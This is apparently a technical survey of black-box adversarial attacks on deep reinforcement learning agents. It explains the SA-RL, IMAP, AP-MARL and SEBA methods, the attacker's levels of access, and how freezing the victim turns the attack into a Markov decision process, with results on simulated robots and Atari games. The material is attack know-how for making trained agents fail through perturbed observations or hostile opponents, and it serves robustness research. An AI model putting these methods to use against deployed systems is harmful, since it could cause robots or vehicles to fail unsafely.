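# Black-box adversarial policies against reinforcement learning agents, learned without a surrogate model

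## What an adversarial policy is and what the attacker is allowed to know

An adversarial policy is a policy that an attacker trains by reinforcement learning to make another trained agent fail. The agent under attack is called the victim. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) that a simulated humanoid that has to run past its opponent and cross a finish line can lose 86% of its games to an adversary that lies on the ground and never stands up.

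The attacker in that experiment could run the victim and watch what it did, but could not inspect its network. Researchers call this black-box access. Most outsiders have only this kind of access, because developers usually keep a deployed agent's weights private. Developers can also use the technique, since a search aimed at one agent can find failures that ordinary opponents and random noise never provoke.

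The 2019 method, which later papers call AP-MARL, trains an opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced SA-RL, which learns small distortions of what the victim observes. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proposed IMAP (Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy), which works in both settings and gives the attacker an extra reward for exploring.

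### The reinforcement learning behind the attack

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (for a simulated robot, the positions and velocities of its joints), takes an action $a_t$ and receives a number, the reward $r_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A problem with this structure is a Markov decision process. The agent's rule for acting is its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state; in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes it. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

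$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average choice in that state.

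Adding a second agent to the environment turns the problem into a two-player Markov game. Each player has its own set of actions and its own reward function, and the next state depends on both players' actions. If the game is zero-sum, the adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's.

Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by adjusting the network's parameters $\theta$ directly. The agent plays for $N$ time steps, estimates the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of each action it took, and moves the parameters along

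$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

so that actions with a positive advantage become likelier and the rest rarer. The trouble is step size. Repeated updates on the same batch of play often produce "destructively large policy updates", in the words of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, whose *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) offered a remedy. Their algorithm, PPO, is the one that AP-MARL and IMAP both run. It compares the new policy with the one that collected the data through a ratio $\rho_t(\theta)$: the probability that the new policy gives to the action taken at step $t$, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. PPO then maximises an average over the batch, written $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$:

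$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta), 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

The product $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ grows when the new policy favours good actions and avoids bad ones. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as it was does not increase the objective further. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the estimate pessimistic. If an action has an advantage of −1 and its probability has risen by half, the clipped term is −1.2 and the unclipped term is −1.5. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still lowers the action's probability.

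Clipping makes a large difference in practice. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

Nothing in the formula refers to the victim. An attacker that runs PPO needs the states it observes, its own actions and some reward to maximise. It estimates the advantage with its own value function, which it learns during training. An attack by reinforcement learning therefore doesn't need the victim's gradients.

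### Where an attack enters

An attacker can attack the victim while it is still learning or after its developer has deployed it. Attacks during training, called poisoning, corrupt the data or rewards the victim learns from, so that it learns a policy the attacker chose. With an adversarial policy, the attacker targets a victim whose policy is finished and looks for situations in which that policy already acts badly.

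An attacker can create such situations in two main ways. In an observation attack, the attacker adds a small bounded change to the victim's input. If the true state is $s$ and the attacker picks a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon$, the victim acts as if it were in $s + \delta$ while the world stays at $s$. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a noisy GPS reading, which does not move the car. In an opponent attack, the attacker controls another agent in the victim's environment and affects the victim only through that agent's actions.

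Gleave and colleagues argued that the opponent attack is usually more realistic than the observation attack. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car, but cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels of its camera image or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders to an exchange, but cannot alter the record of other people's orders. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the same case for online games, because an attacker would have to break into the game server to change what an agent sees, but anyone can log in and play. However, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention possible ways to carry out observation attacks in the physical world: malicious code in the software that processes camera images, and interference with the wireless link between a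 robot and its computer. Their taxonomy also includes attacks on the victim's actions and on the environment's dynamics, such as a change to the road surface.

### The attacks of 2017

The first attacks on policy networks used gradients. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, borrowed the fast gradient sign method from work on image classifiers. It computes how a loss $J$ changes with each pixel of the input $x$, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss:

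$$\eta = \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $y$ is the action the policy currently prefers, so the perturbation $\eta$ pushes the policy away from it. On four Atari games, against agents trained with three algorithms, a shift of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ (on pixel values from 0 to 1) in many cases cut the score by half or more. Storing the image in the usual 8 bits erases a change that small.

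Other papers studied how rarely an attacker can interfere and still do damage. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked a Pong agent only in frames where the agent's value function was above a threshold, which meant it was close to scoring. About 120 perturbations per episode timed this way did much more damage than 125 at regular intervals. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) reported large drops in reward in five Atari games from perturbing a quarter of the time steps.

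An attacker without access to the victim's gradients could use those of another network. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this with image classifiers. They queried a remote classifier, trained a local substitute on the labels it returned, and used the substitute to compute adversarial images. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of those images. Huang and colleagues adapted the idea loosely to policies. They trained a second agent on the same game, without trying to copy the victim, and relied on the two agents sharing weaknesses. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less about the victim. Perturbations computed from an agent with the same training algorithm lowered the victim's score less than those computed from the victim's own gradients. Perturbations from an agent with a different algorithm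 lowered it even less, though the drop was still significant in most games.

Attackers can also use transfer to poison an agent's training. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained a replica alongside a Pong agent that was still learning, and used the replica to work out which changes to the game's frames would teach the agent the wrong moves. Their attacker did not know the agent's architecture or weights, but it had to know or estimate the agent's reward function.

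### Levels of access

"Black-box" has since been used for attackers with quite different privileges. Zhang and colleagues describe SA-RL as running the victim as a black box, which is true in the sense that it needs no gradients. But at every step the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's reward, and Zheng and colleagues object that an outsider would not have that reward. The deployed product contains only the policy network, while the developer keeps the training reward and the value function.

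Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, defend giving the attacker access to the victim's reward. They point out that in a game such as StarCraft II, reward depends on wins, enemies killed and resources collected, all of which the players can see. This is a fair point about games with a public score but a weak one about robots, because a walking robot's reward typically contains penalties on large actions and contact forces, with weights that the developer chose and never published. According to Zheng and colleagues, the method of Gong, Yang and colleagues in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (2022) also requires the victim's value function. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, assume white-box access, with an adversary that reads the victim's activations, value estimate and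 action probabilities during play.

Other attackers see only the victim's behaviour but build a model from it. Wu and colleagues approximate the victim's policy from its observed moves and use the copy to find when the victim attends most to its opponent. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) calls its setting "strict black-box", but it trains proxy agents by imitation and uses them to compute the perturbations. *SEBA* (2025), an attack on agents that act from images, uses no gradients from the victim but trains a "shadow critic" and a model of the environment.

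| Level of access | What the attacker can use | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The victim's weights, gradients or activations | Gradient attacks of Huang and colleagues and Kos and Song; adversarial policies of Casper and colleagues |
| Value function or training reward | Numbers from the victim's training, without its weights | SA-RL as Zhang and colleagues published it; Guo and colleagues; Gong and colleagues |
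| Black-box with a surrogate model | The victim's behaviour or its training environment, and a network trained to stand in for it | Transfer attacks of Huang and colleagues; Wu and colleagues; *SEBA* |
| Black-box without a surrogate model | The victim's behaviour and whether it succeeded | AP-MARL; IMAP; SA-RL as Zheng and colleagues reran it |

SA-RL appears twice because it can be trained with either of two rewards. To compare it with IMAP on equal terms, Zheng and colleagues replaced its training reward with a simple success-or-failure signal, which they also gave to IMAP. A published SA-RL score means little unless the reader knows which reward the attacker received.

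The bottom row also includes attacks other than adversarial policies. Xiao and colleagues estimate the victim's gradient by nudging each input value up and down and recording how the output changes. This takes two queries per input value, or more than 14,000 for a single 84-by-84 greyscale frame, and they class it as too slow to run in real time. The attacker must also be able to feed the victim chosen inputs, which someone who only plays against it cannot do.

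### Two meanings of "surrogate", and a third

The signal of success or failure has an unfortunate name in the IMAP paper, where it is the "surrogate reward". It has nothing to do with a surrogate model. A surrogate model is a network that the attacker trains to imitate the victim's policy or value function. It costs data and computing time, and it can be wrong about the victim. The success signal involves no learning at all. The attacker reads it off the world:

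$$\hat{r}^{\nu} = \mathbb{1}(\text{the victim succeeds}),$$

which is 1 if the robot ran far enough, reached its target or won the game, and 0 otherwise. The attacker's reward is the negative of this. What makes the signal hard to use is how little it conveys, since an attacker may play a whole episode and get one bit at the end. IMAP therefore uses a "surrogate reward" and no surrogate model, and AP-MARL too learns from nothing more than who won. To complete the confusion, PPO's clipped formula is a "surrogate objective" in the optimisation literature, because the algorithm maximises it in place of the true return.

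### What a black-box attacker still gets

Even the attacker in the bottom row of the table has considerable advantages. The victim never changes during the attack, and the attacker can play against it without limit, which in practice requires a simulator. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps. That is less than 3% of the number used to train the victims, but the humanoid running game lasts at most 500 steps in the version Zheng and colleagues use, so 20 million steps is at least 40,000 games, too many to play with physical robots. The attacker in IMAP also receives the full current state of the environment, which in the two-player games includes the bodies of both robots.

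The assumption that the victim is frozen is the easiest of these to defend. Gleave and colleagues note that where safety matters, it is standard practice to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults. Game companies also keep their agents fixed, but for a different reason. Wu and colleagues observe that retraining a strong agent takes a great many recorded games, so a developer cannot do it after every loss.

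Unlimited play is plausible for a product that an attacker can buy or copy and run on its own hardware. But an attacker with a copy may also be able to extract the weights, and would then have no reason to use a black-box method. Unlimited play with hidden weights is most plausible when the hardware protects the network, or when a public server lets anyone challenge a fixed opponent.

This threat model fits badly where the developer controls access to the agent. Casper and colleagues point out that the number of interactions is generally limited for systems behind an API, the interface through which outsiders use a company's model. The attacker also needs a simulator to train in. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that access to the original training environment may be impossible, and *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent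 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly criticizes the knowledge that attacks on deployed agents tend to assume. An attacker can build its own simulator or, as Guo and colleagues suggest for games with hidden rewards, train the adversary where the rewards are visible and then use it in the real game. Success then depends on how closely the practice environment matches the real one.

The assumptions about the attacker's access are least realistic for observation attacks. The attacker must read the victim's true state and rewrite its input at every time step, without seeing the network that receives it. An intruder with that much control over a robot's sensors could quite possibly copy the network too. For these attacks, black-box access makes more sense as a condition for testing an agent than as a description of a likely attacker.

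## How a fixed victim turns the attack into a learning problem, and attacks through observations

A frozen victim never adapts, so the attacker can treat the victim and the environment as one larger environment and train in it with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This is much simpler than training two agents against each other, where each agent's opponent keeps changing and a strategy that works early in training may fail later.

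### Merging the victim with the environment

The opponent attack is the easier case to write down. Gleave and colleagues start from a two-player Markov game in which the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$, the victim takes action $a_\nu$, and a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ gives the probability of each next state. The victim draws its action from a fixed policy $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$. Averaging over that draw removes the victim's action from the formula:

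$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

The adversary's reward changes in the same way. The original reward $R_\alpha$ depends on both players' actions, and the new reward $R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s')$ is $R_\alpha$ with the victim's action drawn from $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$. The game is then a Markov decision process in which the adversary is the only decision-maker.

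Suppose that in some state the victim steps left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. If the adversary lies down, the victim falls half the time when it steps left and a tenth of the time when it steps right. The chance of a fall is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. An adversary that tries lying down often enough will learn how well this works without needing to know how the victim chose its step.

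By a standard result, every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Because the reduction turns the attack on a frozen victim into such a process, the attacker can act optimally without randomness or memory of earlier steps.

An attacker with the simulator's source code knows $T$ exactly, but $T_\alpha$ also depends on $\pi_\nu$, which a black-box attacker does not know. If the attacker knew both, it could in principle compute the best attack by planning, without playing any games. Without $\pi_\nu$, it has to run the victim, and each time step gives it one more sample of the victim's choices.

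The derivation assumes that the victim acts only on the current state. In three of the four games Gleave and colleagues used, the victims were recurrent networks (LSTMs), which carry memory from one step to the next. The game state and the victim's memory together still form a Markov decision process, but a black-box attacker cannot see the memory. The attacker's problem is therefore partially observable, and the guarantee about memoryless attacks no longer holds. PPO still runs on such problems, and an attacker can compensate by having its own memory. When Zhang and colleagues attacked recurrent victims in 2021, they gave the adversary a recurrent network.

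### Distorting what the victim observes

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the formal model of observation attacks, called a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process by giving each state $s$ a set $\mathcal{B}(s)$ of states that the adversary may show the victim in place of $s$. Usually $\mathcal{B}(s)$ is a small neighbourhood, such as all states in which every coordinate is within $\varepsilon$ of its value in $s$. At each step the adversary picks some $\hat{s}$ from $\mathcal{B}(s)$ and shows it to the victim.

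With the victim's policy $\pi$ fixed, the adversary again faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its actions are the states it can show, and its transition function is

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

The policy in this formula receives the false state $\hat{s}$, while the physics $p$ starts from the true state $s$. The whole attack consists of this mismatch. The adversary's reward, for any $\hat{s}$ in $\mathcal{B}(s)$, is the negative of what the victim can expect to earn on the way from $s$ to $s'$:

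$$\hat{R}(s, \hat{s}, s') = -\frac{\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, R(s, a, s')}{\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)}.$$

The fraction is needed because several of the victim's actions may lead to the same next state. It averages their rewards, weighting each action by how likely it was to have caused the transition. In practice the adversary doesn't have to compute it, because it sees the reward $r_t$ that the victim received and takes $-r_t$ as its own. The adversary's reward for picking a state outside $\mathcal{B}(s)$ is a large negative constant, so an optimal adversary never does so.

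If the policy and the environment are known and small enough, a computer can calculate the victim's worst-case value exactly. That value satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in \mathcal{B}(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right],$$

and repeatedly substituting the right-hand side for the left converges to the solution from any starting guess. No attack that stays inside $\mathcal{B}$ can push the victim's expected return lower.

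An observation attacker has less direct power than an opponent because it can affect the world only through the victim's actions. The 2020 paper illustrates this with a three-state toy example. The best policy without an attack takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. If an adversary shows this policy the second state in place of the first, and the first in place of the others, the policy chooses the wrong action in every state and its total reward drops to zero. A policy that acts at random in all three states earns less without an attack, but the adversary cannot reduce its reward because its actions don't depend on its observations.

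The same paper gives a limit on the damage. The most that an optimal adversary can take from the victim's value in any state is

$$\alpha \max_{s} \max_{\hat{s} \in \mathcal{B}(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\right), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|,$$

where the total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. A victim that hardly changes its behaviour when its input changes slightly is therefore hard to hurt. As a guarantee, though, the bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while two values can never differ by more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound only becomes informative when perturbations shift the victim's action probabilities by about 1% or less.

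The victim has a harder problem than the attacker when the attack is on its observations. Against a fixed opponent, the victim would also face an ordinary Markov decision process, but a fixed observation attacker makes its problem partially observable because it can no longer tell which state it is in. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general when the attacker can alter observations.

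McMahan and colleagues showed that the attacker's problem, by contrast, is still a Markov decision process if the attacker keeps track of what has happened within the current time step. They divided each step into four moments, at which the world enters a state, the victim observes it, the victim acts, and the victim receives its reward. An attacker may interfere at any of them. Since the attacker now acts four times per step and is rewarded only at the end, they set its discount factor to $\gamma^{1/4}$, which compounds to $\gamma$ over a full step. In a finite environment, this process is only polynomially larger than the original. An attacker with full knowledge can compute the optimal attack in polynomial time, and one without it can learn the optimal attack from a polynomial number of samples. These results cover finite environments and a class with linear structure, but not a neural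 network attacking a simulated robot. There, the reduction still defines the attacker's objective, but training is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

### A victim with no neural network

A victim could go wrong under an observation attack because its neural network misreads a slightly altered input, as image classifiers do, or because its policy is fragile even if the network reads every input perfectly. Zhang and colleagues isolated policy fragility in 2021 using a gridworld, a small board of cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time.

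The agent earns +1 for reaching a target cell, which ends the game, and −1 whenever it enters a trap. The discount factor is 0.9. Policy iteration, an exact method that stores the best action for every cell in a table, finds a policy that reaches the target. The method uses no neural network and introduces no approximation error.

The adversary may report any of the four neighbouring cells in place of the agent's true one. It earns +1 when the agent enters a trap and −1 when the agent reaches the target. Solving the adversary's decision process gives an attack that keeps the agent away from the target and repeatedly sends it into a trap. For example, suppose there is a trap directly below the agent. The agent would move right from its true cell, but the correct move from the cell to its left is down. If the adversary reports the cell to the left, the agent steps down into the trap.

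Zhang and colleagues report the agent's reward under attack as minus infinity. This must be the undiscounted sum of the penalties, because with a discount factor of 0.9, even an agent that entered a trap at every step forever would lose only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in discounted reward.

The policy in this example is optimal and the agent reads its input exactly as given, so a better network would not help. The weakness comes from the task, in which neighbouring cells require different moves and the wrong move has bad consequences. But a one-cell shift is a large error on a small board, and the example does not show how often policies are this fragile under the much smaller distortions that researchers use on robots.

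Memory can remove the weakness. Zhang and colleagues used a solver for partially observable problems to find a policy that takes past observations into account. A controller with eight internal states was enough to earn close to the full reward against the same adversary. An agent that remembers where it was can presumably work out when a reported position is false. But the solver computed this policy for a known adversary, so the result is weak evidence of how the policy would do against a new one.

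### The SA-RL algorithm

In the gridworld, a computer can solve the adversary's problem exactly. For a robot with continuous joint angles it cannot, and SA-RL replaces the exact solution with a neural network that PPO trains by trial and error. The attacker starts with an untrained network and repeats the following steps until it has a batch of data:

1. The adversary's network reads the true state $s$ and outputs a probability distribution. The algorithm samples a perturbation $\Delta$ from it, with one entry for every number in the victim's observation.
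2. The algorithm projects $s + \Delta$ onto the allowed set $\mathcal{B}(s)$ to get $\hat{s}$. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, this is simple clipping: with $\varepsilon = 0.075$, an entry of 0.2 becomes 0.075.
3. The victim receives $\hat{s}$ and chooses an action $a$, as it would in normal use.
4. The environment carries out $a$ from the true state $s$ and returns the victim's reward $r_t$ and the next state $s'$.
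5. The algorithm stores $(s, \Delta, -r_t, s')$, with the sign of the reward reversed.

PPO then updates the adversary's network on the batch, and the next batch begins. The algorithm stores the perturbation as it was before clipping, so the clipping, like the victim, becomes part of the environment the adversary learns about. This removes the need for the large penalty for forbidden states.

Once trained, the adversary takes little compute to run. Each time step requires one pass through a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the attacker does not have to query the victim before deciding what to show it. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they call the method an "optimal" attack, because a trained network only approximates the optimal adversary.

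### What the original experiment found

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-RL on four simulated robots that earn reward mainly for running forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each victim's observation contains between 11 numbers (Hopper) and 111 (Ant). The budget $\varepsilon$ was between 0.05 and 0.15 per coordinate.

They compared SA-RL with uniform random noise and four earlier attacks, running each for 50 episodes. The critic attack uses the gradient of a value function to look for observations that lead to bad actions. MAD (maximal action difference) looks for the perturbation that changes the victim's action the most. Robust Sarsa trains an action-value function for the victim, then uses it to find harmful perturbations. The Snooping attack trains an imitation of the victim on 100 episodes of its behaviour, runs MAD on the imitation,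 and applies the resulting perturbations to the real victim. The average rewards for victims trained with ordinary PPO were as follows.

| Task and budget | No attack | Random noise | Critic | Snooping | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 1464 | 2234 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 3424 | 2786 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
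| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 5761 | 1637 | 1836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 4934 | 3668 | 1759 | 268 | −872 |

SA-RL was the strongest attack on all four robots, although, unlike MAD and robust Sarsa, it cannot use the victim's gradients. The robots' behavior under the attacks differed more than their rewards did. Robust Sarsa made the Ant and the HalfCheetah stop moving, which leaves them with a small positive reward, while SA-RL made them run the wrong way.

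A likely reason is that SA-RL's objective covers the rest of the episode, while MAD picks whatever perturbation changes the current action most, whether or not the change does any harm. SA-RL can therefore choose a perturbation that looks harmless at first but leads to a much worse position later. SA-RL also beat robust Sarsa and MAD on victims that Zhang and colleagues had trained in 2020 to respond smoothly to small changes in their input. One of these, an Ant, earned 4,292 without an attack, 3,412 under the strongest earlier attack and 2,511 under SA-RL.

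For each victim, Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 SA-RL adversaries with different learning rates and other settings, and reported the victim's lowest reward against any of them. This is reasonable for measuring how badly a victim can fail, since one successful adversary is enough to prove a weakness. But it overstates what an attacker should expect from a single training run, and an attacker with limited access to the victim could not train that many. The comparison with robust Sarsa is also uneven, because robust Sarsa got only 30 attempts. Some of SA-RL's lead may come from this, especially on Hopper, where the gap is 158 points. The 1,140-point gap on Ant is too large to be luck in the evaluation, since the average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 60.

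In the full results, robust Sarsa reduced the victim's reward further than SA-RL did in 5 of the 28 combinations of robot and victim. The seven kinds of victim included recurrent ones and ones that had trained in alternation with a learned adversary. An optimal adversary would do at least as well as any other attack with the same budget, so PPO probably stopped short of the optimum in at least some of these five cases, although some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between episodes.

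### Replacing the victim's reward

Zheng and colleagues objected to the fifth step of the SA-RL algorithm, which needs the victim's training reward. In their own tests, they used the success signal instead.

The reduction allows this replacement because the transition function $\hat{p}$ does not contain a reward, so the adversary's problem remains a Markov decision process whatever reward the adversary maximizes. McMahan and colleagues write the attacker's reward as a general function $g(s, a, r)$. Setting $g = -r$ gives SA-RL. An attacker that wants the victim to copy a target policy could instead set its reward to 1 whenever the victim takes the target policy's action.

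Learning from the success signal is harder because, unlike the training reward, it doesn't immediately show that a perturbation slowed the robot slightly. Early in training, the victim may succeed in every episode of a batch. All the perturbations then appear equally ineffective, so the estimated advantages are close to zero and give PPO no indication of how to improve the adversary. SA-RL explores only by adding random noise to the adversary's output, so it depends on a failure happening by chance.

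A sparse signal makes SA-RL unreliable but does not always make it fail. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the effect varied greatly between robots. On a version of Walker2d that rewards only reaching the line, SA-RL lowered the victim's average score only from 0.95 to 0.85 after 5 million samples. On the equivalent version of Hopper, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.01.

The replacement also changes the attacker's objective. Under the success signal, an Ant that stands still and an Ant that runs backwards have both failed, so the attacker gains nothing by making a stationary Ant run backwards. The original experiment produced negative rewards because its attacker was rewarded for every further step in the wrong direction.

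An attacker can also design a reward that arrives at every step. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) did this for attacks on the victim's actions, where the attacker adds a perturbation to the command that the victim sends to its motors. It used the same reduction, treating the victim as part of the environment, and trained the attacker with PPO. The victim was a simulated vehicle driving to a goal, and the attacker tried to steer it to a different point. At each step, the attacker's reward was how much closer the vehicle had moved to that point, minus 1 if the vehicle was at its own goal. The attacker needs the vehicle's position to compute this reward, but not the victim's training rewards.

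After the attacker had trained for 5 million steps, the victim in the simpler of two tasks reached the attacker's point about 11 times per 1,000-step episode and its own goal less than once. In the harder task, where the vehicle was a car, it reached the attacker's point 5.5 times and its own goal 4.7 times, with large differences between runs. The victim could resist because it still observed its true position after each altered action and could steer back, which a victim of an observation attack cannot do.

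Lee and colleagues also found that an attacker did better when it received only the victim's actions and the distance to the chosen point than when it also received the victim's sensor readings. With the sensor readings, the attacker in the simpler task reached its point only about 6 times per episode. Extra information cannot make the best possible attack worse, since an attacker can ignore it, so the shorter input must have been easier to learn from.

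The method depends on the attacker being able to measure distance to a target, which suits navigation well. If the attacker just wants a walking robot to fall, a designed reward would need a measure of how close the robot is to falling, and the attacker would have to guess at one.

### Images, and other routes since 2025

SA-RL has more trouble with victims that act from camera images, because the adversary has to choose one number for every number in the victim's observation. The Ant's observation has 111 numbers, while a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168, and random variation in so many dimensions rarely finds anything useful.

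*SEBA* tests this by running SA-RL, which it calls OPTIMAL, on five robot control tasks with image input, allowing changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range. After 4 million training steps, SA-RL had lowered the reward from 859 to 272 on a running task, but only from 871 to 593 on a reaching task. It had even less effect on three Atari games. For example, the score fell from 8,858 to 7,400 in Alien and from 34 to 32 in Freeway.

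SEBA lowered the rewards on the running and reaching tasks to 1.6 and 0.3. It trains a critic to estimate the victim's future reward from the perturbed image and the victim's action, then trains a second network, the generator, to produce perturbations for which the critic predicts low reward. Its advantage over SA-RL is that the critic is the attacker's own network, so the attacker can compute a gradient that shows how to adjust all 21,168 numbers in the perturbation at once. PPO uses only how well or badly each whole perturbation turned out. But SEBA assumes that less is hidden from the attacker. Although it doesn't imitate the victim's policy, its critic is a model of the victim's value under attack, learned from the victim's reward at every step. The objection to the original SA-RL also applies to SEBA.

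An attacker may not need to search all the pixels. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that acts on an internal model of its world instead of on single images. They found that the most harmful perturbations over an episode lie close to a space of far fewer dimensions than the image. Their attack adjusts 32 coefficients instead of 12,288 pixel values, and it lowered the reward on a walking task by 26%. A black-box attacker that had to learn only 32 numbers per step would have a much easier problem than SA-RL has on images. However, Wang and colleagues found the 32 directions using gradients from the victim's value function, and they did not test whether an outsider could find them from the victim's behaviour alone.

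Other recent attacks avoid training against the victim. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker that has only recordings of the task being done safely, which need not show the victim. The attacker uses these recordings to train a policy and a model of the safety constraints. During the attack, it reads the current observation, uses these models to search for a harmful perturbation, and sends only the final result to the victim. The attacker therefore needs no practice runs, queries or reward. It still relies on a stand-in for the victim, and the attack is likely to weaken if the victim solves the task differently from whoever made the recordings.

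*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also avoids using a surrogate model, but only for victims that work in teams. Its Misalign attack trains a network to predict each agent's observations from those of its teammates. The attacker then looks for small perturbations that make the predictions fail, so that the agents no longer have a consistent view of the situation. The attack uses no actions, rewards or queries, and observations from 1,000 time steps can be enough to train it.

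The Hadamard attack, a second method in the same paper, does not read the observations. It adds a fixed pattern to each agent's input, with the patterns chosen to be orthogonal so that they push the agents' beliefs in unrelated directions. An attacker could do this by spoofing a position sensor without seeing its true reading. This is a much weaker requirement than SA-RL's, which is knowing the true state at every step. However, neither of the paper's methods learns from the victim's failures, and with a single victim there is no shared understanding among agents to disrupt.

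## Attacking as an opponent in a shared environment

An attacker that plays as the victim's opponent can change what the victim observes only by moving its own body, within the physics of the simulator and the rules of the game. Gleave and colleagues were the first to show that this is enough to defeat well-trained agents.

### Four games between simulated robots

Their games come from earlier work by Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI and run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

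- **You Shall Not Pass:** Two humanoids start face to face. The runner wins by crossing a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner fails.
- **Kick and Defend:** This is a penalty shootout. The kicker wins by scoring. Otherwise the goalie wins, provided it has stayed near the goal.
- **Sumo Humans:** Two humanoids wrestle on a round arena, and the winner is the one still standing after the other has fallen.
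- **Sumo Ants:** Two four-legged robots play the same game.

The victims were the runner, three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers and four ants. Bansal and colleagues had trained them by self-play, in which agents improve by playing against each other. Each victim trained against randomly chosen older versions of its partner for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Since the partner was trying to win, one might expect the victims to cope well with hostile opponents.

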